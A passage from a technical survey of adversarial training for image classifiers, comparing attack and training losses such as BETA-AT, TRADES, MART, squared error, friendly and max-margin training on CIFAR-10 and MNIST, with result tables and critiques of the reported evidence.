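Cross-entropy with Euclidean PGD found almost no errors in the ordinary network, yet training with it reduced the error under the reflected attack from 25.6% to 3.4%. Mianjy and Arora conclude that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack. A likely reason is that an untrained network has scores near zero, where the two gradients have about the same length, so the cross-entropy attack would work early in training and weaken as the network becomes confident.

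### Reflected cross-entropy on CIFAR-10

With ten classes, the reflected attack maximises the log-probability of the strongest wrong class, which adds almost no computation. For logits of (3, 2, 1), with the first class correct, the coefficients on the logit gradients are (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090). This attack lowers the third logit slightly, whereas cross-entropy raises it.Mianjy and Arora trained a PreActResNet for 20 passes with four perturbation bounds and four numbers of attack steps. In every case the test bound was 8/255. These are the results for training at 8/255, where each cell gives robust accuracy followed by clean accuracy:

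| Attack steps in training | Cross-entropy attack | Reflected attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.06%, 90.48% | 20.10%, 90.56% |
| 4 | 34.21%, 87.75% | 34.19%, 87.85% |
| 16 | 48.92%, 78.40% | 48.79%, 78.38% |
| 32 | 48.94%, 77.93% | 48.83%, 77.98% |

Increasing the number of steps from two to sixteen raised robust accuracy by almost 29 points, while changing the loss moved it by about a tenth of a point. The reflected attack gave higher robust accuracy in five of the sixteen combinations of bound and step count, and lower in the other eleven. The average difference was −0.11 points and the largest was −0.60. Mianjy and Arora conclude that the reflected loss has no significant effect here.

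If the attack used sign steps, as PGD usually does under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, the gradient explanation predicts this result. With sign steps, the size of the gradient doesn't matter, so any remaining benefit has to come from choosing better among the wrong classes.

The test attack also limits the conclusion. Mianjy and Arora used fifty-step PGD with ten restarts on cross-entropy, the same loss that the baseline's training attack maximised. This test could miss perturbations that an attack on each wrong class would find, so it could hide a difference in either direction. The weakness of Gowal and colleagues' margin-trained networks appeared only under such an attack.

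### Training with BETA

Robey and colleagues use BETA, their attack that targets each wrong class, in a training method called BETA-AT. BETA-AT trains the weights to minimise cross-entropy, as in standard adversarial training, but on examples perturbed by BETA.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$. From each run, they tested the checkpoint that did best on held-out images and the last checkpoint. APGD is Croce and Hein's version of PGD with automatic step sizes. Each cell gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint, then that of the last.

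| Training method | Clean | APGD | Ten-step BETA | PGD-40 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.71%, 83.21% | 44.36%, 42.62% | 43.64%, 40.21% | 45.91%, 39.45% | 46.74%, 39.90% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02%, 86.67% | 41.44%, 41.02% | 42.62%, 42.61% | 43.94%, 42.56% | 44.02%, 43.22% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37%, 85.30% | 44.32%, 44.12% | 44.54%, 44.36% | 45.22%, 45.00% | 45.67%, 45.39% |
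| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11%, 81.72% | 45.27%, 45.25% | 46.91%, 45.90% | 49.20%, 48.70% | 49.96%, 48.67% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA-AT and PGD-10 differed in robust accuracy under APGD by only 0.04 points, or four of the 10,000 test images. BETA-AT's clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher, so its trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy was slightly better. At the last checkpoint, BETA-AT was 1.5 points more robust under APGD and 2.1 points more accurate on clean images.

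More attack steps made BETA-AT more robust but less accurate on clean images. With 20 steps, its best checkpoint was 0.9 points more robust than PGD-10 under APGD and 1.6 points less accurate on clean images. MART modifies the training loss, and Gowal and colleagues found it prone to gradient masking. Its best checkpoint reached 45.00% accuracy under APGD and 78.80% on clean images.

### Does BETA remove robust overfitting?

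Robey and colleagues claim that BETA-AT eliminates robust overfitting, which they attribute to using cross-entropy as the attack loss. Their learning curves show the usual late decline in robust test accuracy for PGD-10 but not for BETA-AT.

The contrast is larger than the APGD column shows. The last PGD-10 checkpoint had 42.62% accuracy under APGD but 39.45% under forty-step PGD, which is normally the weaker attack. The network cannot be more robust than its lowest score, so 42.62% overestimates its robustness. The table doesn't give the loss or number of steps used for APGD, so the cause is unclear.

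Taking the lowest score for each checkpoint gives a more consistent comparison. PGD-10 training falls from 43.64% at its best checkpoint to 39.45% at its last, while ten-step BETA-AT falls from 44.32% to 44.12%. BETA-AT's lead therefore grows from 0.7 points at the best checkpoint to 4.7 at the last, which is stronger evidence that it reduced robust overfitting in this experiment than the APGD scores provide. "Eliminates" is still an exaggeration for the other versions, since the five-step version lost 1.4 points under PGD-40 and the 20-step version lost 1.3 under PGD-10.

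The choice of checkpoint can also distort such comparisons. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) points out that a checkpoint selected with PGD-10 may be less robust to other attacks than the last checkpoint. The gap in robustness between the selected checkpoint and the last one is a fair measure of overfitting only for the attack used in the selection.

Robey and colleagues report one figure per table cell and don't give the spread between runs. Huang and colleagues' five runs on a similar network varied by 0.1 to 0.5 points under PGD-20. A gain of several points at the last checkpoint is much larger than that, but the differences at the best checkpoint may be noise.

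BETA-AT's ten-step attack also takes nine times as many gradient computations as PGD-10, or about eight times as many counting the weight update. Robey and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and compare BETA-AT's training time with that of PGD and TRADES at up to 20 steps. Even 20 steps require fewer than half the 45 gradient computations of five-step BETA-AT, so no baseline used a comparable amount of computation.

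Something other than the attack loss may have prevented the overfitting. BETA-AT differs from PGD-10 in three ways: it uses the margin loss, attacks each wrong class separately, and keeps the best of nine perturbations. Training with a cross-entropy attack that kept the best of nine random starts would separate the effect of the extra search from that of the loss. Training with an untargeted margin attack would separate the effect of the loss from that of the targets. Gowal and colleagues did train with an untargeted margin attack, but they report only checkpoints chosen by early stopping, so their results do not show whether it prevents robust overfitting.

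BETA-AT discards eight of its nine perturbations before updating the weights. Robey and colleagues describe a smoother version that trains on all nine, weighting the perturbation for class $j$ by

$$\frac{e^{\mu M_j}}{\sum_{k\neq y} e^{\mu M_k}},$$

where $M_j$ is its margin and $\mu$ controls how much weight goes to the largest. They describe the smoothed attack objective, $\frac{1}{\mu}\log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{\mu M_j}$, as a lower bound on the largest margin, but it is an upper bound. If all nine margins are −1 and $\mu=1$, the objective is 1.20 although no perturbation changes the prediction. The algorithm still maximises each margin separately, so this mistake does not affect the perturbations it finds. The paper gives no results for this version.

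### Other explanations of robust overfitting

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, explain robust overfitting without attributing it to the attack loss. Several classes can share a feature, as cars and trucks share wheels. Such features help the network rule out classes that lack them, but they also raise the scores of wrong classes that have them. Late in training, the network can reduce its training loss further only by relying less on these features, which makes it less robust on new images.

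Wei and colleagues measured how much the network used the same features for different classes. This overlap grew until the most robust checkpoint, at pass 108 of 200, and then shrank. They also discuss training with soft labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes and so penalise shared features less. They cite an increase in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% with such labels, and a reduction in robust overfitting.

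Soft labels leave the min-max form of adversarial training unchanged. If they reduce robust overfitting by this much, separate losses are not the only remedy, and the overfitting is weak evidence that cross-entropy is the wrong attack loss. Both explanations could be partly right, since changing the perturbations could also change which features the network learns, but Robey and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

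As a third account, *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) connects robust overfitting to kinks in the adversarial loss, which arise from taking a maximum over perturbations even when the underlying loss is smooth. The paper reduces robust overfitting with an algorithm based on the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of a function. BETA also takes a maximum over perturbations, and adds another over classes, so this account gives no obvious reason why BETA-AT should avoid robust overfitting.

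### Baselines and later comparisons

Robey and colleagues' PGD baseline is weak by published standards. Their best PGD-10 checkpoint had 83.7% clean accuracy and 45.9% accuracy under forty-step PGD. Huang and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 by standard adversarial training and measured similar clean accuracy, 83.0%, but 51.9% under hundred-step PGD. Robey and colleagues' TRADES baseline is also weaker, with 47.8% in the forty-step test, compared with 51.7% in Huang and colleagues' hundred-step test.

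The most robust version of BETA-AT reached 49.2% robust accuracy under forty-step PGD and 45.3% under APGD. The seven-step PGD baseline that Zhang and colleagues trained for their FAST-BAT experiments had 47.05% robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack and 81.43% clean accuracy. The networks and set-ups are similar but not identical, so the comparison cannot show which method is better, but it suggests that a well-tuned PGD baseline could match or beat BETA-AT at the best checkpoint.

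Baselines also vary widely between papers. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports 46.26% accuracy under AutoAttack for its reproduction of standard adversarial training on a WideResNet-34-10. Gowal and colleagues' smaller wide network reached 50.80% under a comparable combination of attacks. This 4.5-point gap between two versions of the same baseline is larger than any effect of the attack loss in Gowal and colleagues' table, so only comparisons within one set-up are informative.

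Later work has added little direct evidence on BETA-AT. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents the same experiments. The 2025 comparison of bilevel methods by Khanduri and colleagues does not include BETA-AT.

### Results by attack loss

The table gives the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, when another attack loss replaces cross-entropy and the training loss stays the same. Where a cell has two figures for Gowal and colleagues, the second is for training with extra images. For Robey and colleagues, the figures compare ten-step BETA-AT with PGD-10 at the best and last checkpoints. The results for calibrated training use $\beta_1=0.05$. Where there are two, the first is for the smaller network and the second is for the larger one.

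| Experiment | Training loss | New attack loss | Test attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Margin | PGD-40, margin | +0.85, +0.07 |
| | | | Stronger combination | −2.01, −3.23 |
| | Cross-entropy | KL | PGD-40, margin | −3.20, −1.97 |
| | | | Stronger combination | −2.27, −1.52 |
| | TRADES | Margin | PGD-40, margin | +0.28, +0.12 |
| | | | Stronger combination | −1.48, −1.16 |
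| | TRADES | KL | PGD-40, margin | −0.34, −0.14 |
| | | | Stronger combination | −0.85, +0.47 |
| Huang and colleagues | Weighted cross-entropy and KL | Margin | PGD-20 | −0.3, +2.0 |
| | | | PGD-100 | −0.4, +1.5 |
| | | | Margin | +0.5, +2.1 |
| | | | Random search | −0.1, +1.8 |
| | Weighted cross-entropy and KL | KL | PGD-10 | Lower (plotted only) |
| Mianjy and Arora, MNIST | Cross-entropy | Reflected, $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_\infty$ PGD, reflected | +0.1 |
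| | Cross-entropy | Reflected, Euclidean | Euclidean PGD, reflected | +2.6 |
| Mianjy and Arora, CIFAR-10, 16 steps at 8/255 | Cross-entropy | Reflected | PGD-50, cross-entropy | −0.12 |
| Robey and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Best of nine targeted margins | PGD-10 | −1.07, +5.49 |
| | | | PGD-40 | −0.69, +5.55 |
| | | | Ten-step BETA | +0.90, +4.15 |
| | | | APGD | −0.04, +1.50 |

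## What happens when the training loss changes?

Standard adversarial training trains the weights to minimise cross-entropy on perturbed images only. TRADES and MART, the best-known alternatives, add terms that compare the network's outputs on the clean and the perturbed image. With these added terms, the attack and the weights can still share a loss or can have separate ones, depending on which terms contain the perturbation.

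### How TRADES splits the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, begin with the two ways in which a network can fail on an image under attack. It may misclassify the clean image already, or it may classify the clean image correctly but change its prediction somewhere in the allowed set. The share of images that fail is therefore a sum:

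$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

If a network misclassifies 15% of clean images and an attack can change the correct prediction on another 30%, its robust error is 45%.

The two parts of robust error, clean error and boundary error, can conflict. In one of their examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between two classes every $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no clean error, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

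TRADES gives each part its own surrogate. With $p$ for the predicted probabilities on the clean image and $q$ for those on the perturbed image, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log p_y + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty relative to the clean cross-entropy. For two classes, Zhang, Xing and colleagues prove that a closely related expression is an upper bound on the gap between the robust error and the lowest achievable clean error. The version for more classes is a heuristic extension of that result.

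The attack in TRADES maximises only the KL term, but no other part of the loss contains the perturbation. TRADES is therefore still a min-max problem, and Danskin's theorem supports its weight update as much as it supports that of standard adversarial training.

Adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues discuss, uses different losses for the attack and the weights. The attack maximises only cross-entropy, while the training loss also includes the distance between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. That distance depends on the perturbation, but the attack does not maximise it. Gowal and colleagues list the method among defences that stronger attacks later broke.

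### What the weight does

The KL penalty draws the two predictions towards each other, so it changes the clean prediction as well as the perturbed one. Suppose the clean logits are (2, 1, 0), the perturbed logits are (1, 1.5, 0), and the first class is correct. The gradients with respect to the logits are:

| Term | On the clean logits | On the perturbed logits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy | (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) | none |
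| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | (0.304, −0.255, −0.049) | (−0.334, 0.302, 0.032) |

Training moves against the gradient, so the penalty raises the correct logit on the perturbed image, which improves robustness. It also lowers the correct logit on the clean image, opposing the cross-entropy. At $\beta=1$ the two terms almost cancel there, leaving a gradient of −0.03 on the correct clean logit. At $\beta=6$, a common setting, the gradient is +1.49, so the update makes this clean prediction less confident.

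Zhang, Xing and colleagues measured the resulting trade-off with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using twenty-step PGD as the test:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight $\beta$ grows, further increases gain less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 increased robust accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8, while raising it from 4 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, an easier task, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

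On a larger network with $\beta=6$, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network from Mądry's group under a similar test. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping explains much of the gap in robust accuracy.

### MART

Wang and colleagues introduced MART in 2020. Its attack maximises ordinary cross-entropy, but the weights minimise a different loss, which Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, write out as

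$$L_{\text{MART}} = -\log q_y - \log\big(1-\max_{k\neq y} q_k\big) + \beta\,(1-p_y)\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the perturbed image. The second grows when any single wrong class becomes probable. The third is the TRADES penalty multiplied by $1-p_y$, the probability that the network gives to wrong classes on the clean image. This multiplier is 0.01 for an image with $p_y=0.99$ and 0.8 for one with $p_y=0.2$, so images that the network misclassifies or is unsure about get the most weight.

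All three terms depend on the perturbation, but the attack maximises only the first. MART therefore uses separate losses for the attack and the weights, and its perturbations may not maximise the training loss. In the three-class example above, cross-entropy contributes 1.10 to the loss and the second term contributes 0.79, so the attack leaves out a substantial part of the loss. Yang and colleagues point out that MART also lacks a theoretical derivation like that of TRADES.

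### The three training losses compared

Gowal and colleagues trained the same 28-layer wide ResNet with all three methods, stopping each run early by the same rule. They tested the networks with their stronger combination of attacks:

| Method | Clean | Robust | Clean (extra images) | Robust (extra images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
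| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES improved robust accuracy by 1.1 points without extra images and by 1.0 points with them. Both gains are several times the spread between repeated runs of the baseline. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 and 2.6 points, respectively. Gowal and colleagues conclude that TRADES with early stopping beats standard adversarial training, contrary to what Rice and colleagues had suggested.

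Standard adversarial training can make a similar trade of clean accuracy for robustness without a new loss, by using a larger perturbation bound. With the training bound raised to 9.6/255 and no extra images, it was 0.1 points less robust than TRADES and 0.9 points more accurate on clean images. Most of what TRADES gained in that setting therefore seems to come from the same trade-off. With extra images, the larger bound gave 89.39% clean accuracy and 58.77% robust accuracy, while TRADES was 0.7 points more robust and one point less accurate on clean images.

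The evidence for MART is weaker. Without extra images, it was as robust as TRADES but 2.2 points less accurate on clean images. With extra images, it was slightly worse than standard adversarial training on both measures. Weak attacks can also greatly overstate its robustness. The 70-layer MART network trained with extra images scored 71.08% under twenty-step PGD, which would have looked like a record, but it lost more than ten points under stronger attacks. A network of the same size that Gowal and colleagues trained with TRADES and several other improvements kept 65.88% under AutoAttack.

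### Variants of the penalty

Yang and colleagues' method, ARoW, changes which images receive the larger penalty by multiplying the KL term by $1-q_y$, computed on the perturbed image, where MART uses the clean one. For an image with $p_y=0.9$ and $q_y=0.3$, MART multiplies the penalty by 0.1 and ARoW by 0.7. The network classifies such an image correctly until it is attacked, so the image counts toward the boundary error. ARoW therefore puts more of its penalty on the boundary error, which is the problem according to TRADES' analysis. Yang and colleagues report that ARoW outperforms both MART and TRADES. The attack may use KL or cross-entropy, but in either case it ignores the factor $1-q_y$, even though that factor also changes with the perturbation.

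HAT, another variant of TRADES, is meant to keep the decision boundary from moving further from the data than robustness requires. It adds a cross-entropy term at $x+2\delta$, twice as far from the image as the adversarial example. The label for that point is the class that a network trained only on clean images predicts at $x+\delta$.

Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) designed *MemLoss* to address forgetting. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they found that the decision boundary after pass 116 through the data misclassified some of the adversarial examples from pass 115. MemLoss therefore stores perturbed images from earlier passes and adds a weighted KL penalty for each one to the TRADES loss. Reusing these images avoids running a new attack, but each one must still go through the network again.

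The methods pair their losses as follows:

| Method | Attack loss | Training terms that contain the current perturbation | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Shared |
| TRADES | KL | KL | Shared, apart from the clean term |
| Logit pairing | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy and distance between outputs | Separate |
| MART | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, wrong-class term, weighted KL | Separate |
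| ARoW | KL or cross-entropy | KL times $1-q_y$ | Separate |
| HAT | KL | KL and cross-entropy at $x+2\delta$ | Separate |
| MemLoss | KL | KL | Shared, apart from the clean and stored terms |

The losses can differ even when the attack and the weight update both use cross-entropy, because the two steps can use different labels. The general algorithm of Zhao and colleagues allows this. An attack that uses the hard label maximises $-\log q_y$, while training on a softened label also rewards some probability on the wrong classes.

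### Two halves of the KL divergence

The gradients in the TRADES example have different origins. On the perturbed logits, the KL divergence has the same gradient as cross-entropy with a soft label, as it does when it serves as an attack loss. On the clean logits $z$, with $z'$ for the perturbed ones, it equals the gradient of a weighted squared error,

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} p_j\,p_k\,\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big]^2,$$

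with the weights $p_j p_k$ and the perturbed logits held fixed. This expression compares the gaps between logits on the two images, and gaps between probable classes count most.

The decoupled KL loss, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2023, splits the KL divergence into a squared-error half and a cross-entropy half so that training can adjust each separately. An attack on the ordinary KL divergence holds the clean prediction fixed, so its gradient comes entirely from the cross-entropy half, while the gradient for the weights comes from both. A method that changes the squared-error half for the weights but keeps an ordinary KL attack uses separate losses for the attack and the weights.

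Two recent methods change the divergence in other ways. *RegMix* (2025) adds KL terms in both directions, $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ and $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, because the divergence is not symmetric. *D2R* (2025) combines KL with squared error, on the grounds that KL reacts to small changes in probability while squared error measures the overall deviation.

### Replacing KL with squared error

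Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object to the target used in the training loss. Suppose the true probability that an image shows a cat is 0.9, and a permitted change to the image lowers it to 0.7. Standard adversarial training still pushes the network towards 0.9 on both images. A network that gave the true probabilities would have a KL loss of 0.12 on the changed image, so a perfect model of the data would not be optimal under this loss. The same is true of the example with alternating labels in the TRADES paper, because the permitted changes there alter the true label.

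Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the network's output on each perturbed image with the true probabilities for that same image. Nobody knows how those probabilities change around a real photograph, so training cannot use SCORE directly. For a distance $D$ that obeys the triangle inequality, however, the ordinary robust loss $R$ bounds it from both sides:

$$|R - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R + C$$

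The constant $C$ is the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the allowed set. The upper bound means that lowering $R$ helps at first. The lower bound means that SCORE can be zero only if $R=C$, and that lowering $R$ from $C$ towards zero forces SCORE back up towards $C$.

Pang and colleagues connect this to robust overfitting. In a one-dimensional toy problem where $C$ is about 0.12, SCORE began to rise once training had pushed the ordinary loss below $C$. Neither this explanation nor the shared-feature account of Wei and colleagues attributes robust overfitting to the attack loss. Pang and colleagues do not call their explanation conclusive, and $C$ is unknown for real images.

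Pang and colleagues replaced KL because it does not obey the triangle inequality, but true distances trained poorly. With a ResNet-18, the sum of absolute differences gave at most 47.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 53.0% for KL and 54.6% for squared error, which is not a true distance either. They prove a weaker bound for squared error, but a bound of the same form holds for KL, so the theory does not explain why squared error does better.

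A more likely reason is that the losses treat very wrong predictions differently. Cross-entropy is 6.9 when the correct class has a probability of 0.001 and grows without limit as that probability falls, whereas the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the label never exceeds 2. Pang and colleagues note that the logarithm in KL can concentrate the gradients on examples that the network has not yet learned.

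In Pang and colleagues' formulation, the attack maximises the same squared error that the weights minimise, so the loss is still shared. Squared error also has the same weakness as cross-entropy when used as an attack loss. For the two ten-class outputs in Robey and colleagues' example, the squared error is 0.88 for the correct prediction and 0.52 for the wrong one, so an attack that maximises it would again select the harmless perturbation.

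Pang and colleagues tested the change under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with five runs per row:

| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | KL | 82.46 ± 0.41% | 48.39 ± 0.14% |
| Standard | Squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14% | 49.41 ± 0.27% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47 ± 0.12% | 49.14 ± 0.16% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05% | 49.44 ± 0.35% |

For standard training, where KL to a hard label is the same as cross-entropy, squared error raised robust accuracy by a point with almost no loss of clean accuracy. For TRADES, the robust gain was within the noise, but clean accuracy rose by two points, which is a better trade-off with no extra computation. The cause is less certain because squared error replaced KL in both the attack and the weight update, and the runs also used a lower initial learning rate and a different attack for choosing checkpoints. A run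 with squared error for the weights and cross-entropy for the attack would show which step benefits.

Pang and colleagues compared larger networks trained with squared error to published TRADES networks trained with KL. Both sets were trained with a million generated images. With squared error, a 28-layer wide ResNet had higher clean accuracy (88.10%, up from 85.97%) and higher AutoAttack accuracy (61.51%, up from 60.73%). A 70-layer network also had higher clean accuracy (88.57%, up from 86.94%), but its AutoAttack accuracy was nearly the same (63.74%, up from 63.58%). On CIFAR-100, the 70-layer network gained 3.5 percentage points of clean accuracy and 0.2 of AutoAttack accuracy.

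These results used $\beta=4$, and this weight matters as much as the choice of loss. At $\beta=6$, squared error gave the 28-layer network averages of 86.64% clean and 60.78% robust accuracy, close to the KL result. Lowering $\beta$ to 3 raised clean accuracy to 88.60% but barely changed robust accuracy, which was 60.89%. Pang and colleagues report no matching series of KL networks with lower weights, so part of the improvement may come from the weight alone. Repeated runs at $\beta=4$ averaged 61.11% robust accuracy, which halves the gain over the published network. However, the published network trained for twice as many passes, which favours the baseline.

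### Gains from data, size and averaging

Gowal and colleagues changed other parts of standard adversarial training one at a time. The table gives the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, relative to their baseline in each data setting:

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| MART loss | +1.13 | −0.16 |
| Training bound of 9.6/255 | +1.01 | +0.36 |
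| Averaging the weights | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU, a smooth replacement for ReLU | +0.8 | +1.13 |
| Network with 186 million weights instead of 36 million | +2.11 | not given |
| Adding 500,000 images | +7.61 | – |

More data had the largest effect, about seven times that of TRADES. How the extra images were selected and mixed into batches mattered about as much as the loss. Selecting them with a different classifier added 0.71 points of robust accuracy, and giving them 70% of each batch instead of 50% added 0.95. But going from 500,000 extra images to a million lowered robust accuracy by 0.23 points, probably because the additional images resembled the CIFAR-10 classes less.

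The record-setting networks of Gowal and colleagues in 2020 had 70 layers and 267 million weights, and used TRADES along with weight averaging and SiLU activations. They reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra training images and 65.88% with them.

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also goes beyond comparing outputs by adding a penalty on correlations among the weights. It reports that this penalty improves existing adversarial training methods, whichever loss they use.

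Changing the loss adds less computation than most other changes to training. With a ten-step attack, TRADES needs about 12 gradient computations per image instead of 11, because the weight update also uses the clean image. A larger network adds much more training time. In Gowal and colleagues' set-up, the 28-layer network reached its peak robust accuracy after an hour and a quarter, and the 70-layer network after four hours.

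## Can an attack that does not seek the worst case train a better model?

Standard adversarial training searches for the perturbation with the highest loss. Several methods use attacks with a different goal, usually because training on the worst perturbations lowers clean accuracy. Some stop as soon as the network misclassifies the image, some penalise visible changes, and others shift the network's internal features without regard to the label. Most of the papers reported both high clean accuracy and good robustness. Stronger tests later showed that some methods had modestly traded robustness for clean accuracy, while others were far less robust than reported.

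### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that PGD often moves an image far past the decision boundary, into another class's region. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of one of its later layers. The clean images formed two separate groups, but after twenty-step PGD the groups overlapped heavily. A network that has to fit both the clean and the perturbed images becomes less accurate.

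Their remedy, friendly adversarial training (FAT), uses the misclassified perturbation with the lowest loss:

$$\hat\delta = \arg\min_{\delta\in S}\ \text{CE}(x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad M(x+\delta)\ge\rho$$

Here $M$ is the margin loss and $\rho$ is a small positive number, so the network must be wrong by at least $\rho$. The paper gives the constraint as a difference between two cross-entropies, which equals the margin loss. If no perturbation meets the constraint, the attack maximises cross-entropy as usual. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise cross-entropy on the perturbed inputs.

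In practice, FAT runs ordinary PGD on cross-entropy and stops it early. The setting $\tau$ is the number of extra steps after the first misclassification. If the margin loss after successive steps is −1.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, then $\tau=0$ returns the third perturbation and $\tau=1$ the fourth. When $\tau=0$, an image that the network already misclassifies stays unchanged. Stopping early can also avoid a failure of cross-entropy, in which ordinary PGD might find a perturbation that causes a misclassification but then leave it for one that has a higher loss and is classified correctly.

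A misclassified image with low loss is enough for an upper bound on the robust error, because any surrogate loss that bounds the 0-1 error from above is at least 1 on every misclassified image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use this to prove a tighter bound than the one from maximising the loss everywhere.

On a wide ResNet, FAT reached 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% under twenty-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for standard adversarial training. With the training bound doubled to 16/255, FAT reached 87.00% and 49.86%. It also needs fewer gradient computations, especially early in training, when a few steps are enough to fool the network. However, the comparison with standard adversarial training is weak because those figures came from an earlier paper, and small differences in training settings can have a large effect. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues,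 2020) found that a slightly different weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can change robust accuracy by more than seven points.

They tested early-stopped PGD against standard training with the same settings for everything else. The network was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and $\tau$ increased by one at each of two points in training:

| Passes at which $\tau$ increased | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
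|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% |
| 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Friendly training seems to raise clean accuracy by three to four points while lowering robustness under PGD-10 by less than one point. Under AutoAttack, robustness falls by 1.9 to 2.6 points. This tradeoff is still usable and resembles what Gowal and colleagues obtained by pairing a KL attack with cross-entropy training. But it contradicts the claim by Zhang, Xu and colleagues that robustness need not compromise clean accuracy.

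### Max-margin adversarial training

A single perturbation bound may be too large for some images and too small for others. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) instead trains the network to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary. Its attack looks for the shortest perturbation that succeeds.

They show why training with a fixed bound can fail to increase an image's distance to the decision boundary. Suppose an image reaches the boundary at a perturbation of 3/255. Training that lowers the loss at 8/255 can still move the boundary closer, to 2/255. They measured the distance for 500 CIFAR-10 training images, using Euclidean perturbations. After standard adversarial training, 37.8% of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

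For each correctly classified image, MMA training works as follows:

1. PGD attacks the image, using the distance found in the previous pass as the bound.
2. A bisection search along the resulting direction finds the point where a smooth version of the margin loss, $\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}-z_y$, equals zero.
3. If the distance to that point is below a threshold $d_{\max}$, the weights minimise cross-entropy there.

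The smooth loss is zero exactly when the correct class has a probability of one half. With more than two classes, the network may still classify such an image correctly, so MMA can stop short of the true boundary.

The weight update looks wrong at first. Cross-entropy at the chosen point is always $\ln 2$, whatever the weights, so its full derivative is zero. The usual update still works because the aim is to increase the distance $d$, and Ding and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions,

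$$\nabla_\theta d = -C\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*), \qquad C>0,$$

where $L$ is the margin loss and its gradient treats $\delta^*$ as fixed. (Their printed formula omits the minus sign, but their text uses the right direction.) For example, if the loss at distance $d$ is $2d-t$, with $t$ a weight, the boundary is at $d=t/2$. Raising $t$ by 0.1 lowers the loss at the old boundary by 0.1 and moves the boundary out by 0.05. Including the implicit gradient would cancel the update entirely.

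Ding and colleagues found that the first version of MMA made the loss very flat around the images, which made it harder for its own PGD attack to find the shortest perturbation. They added cross-entropy on clean images, with a weight of one third, and the loss became steeper.

They then compared the method with others on CIFAR-10, using repeated PGD attacks together with perturbations transferred from other networks:

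| Training method | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, bound 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| PGD, bound 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
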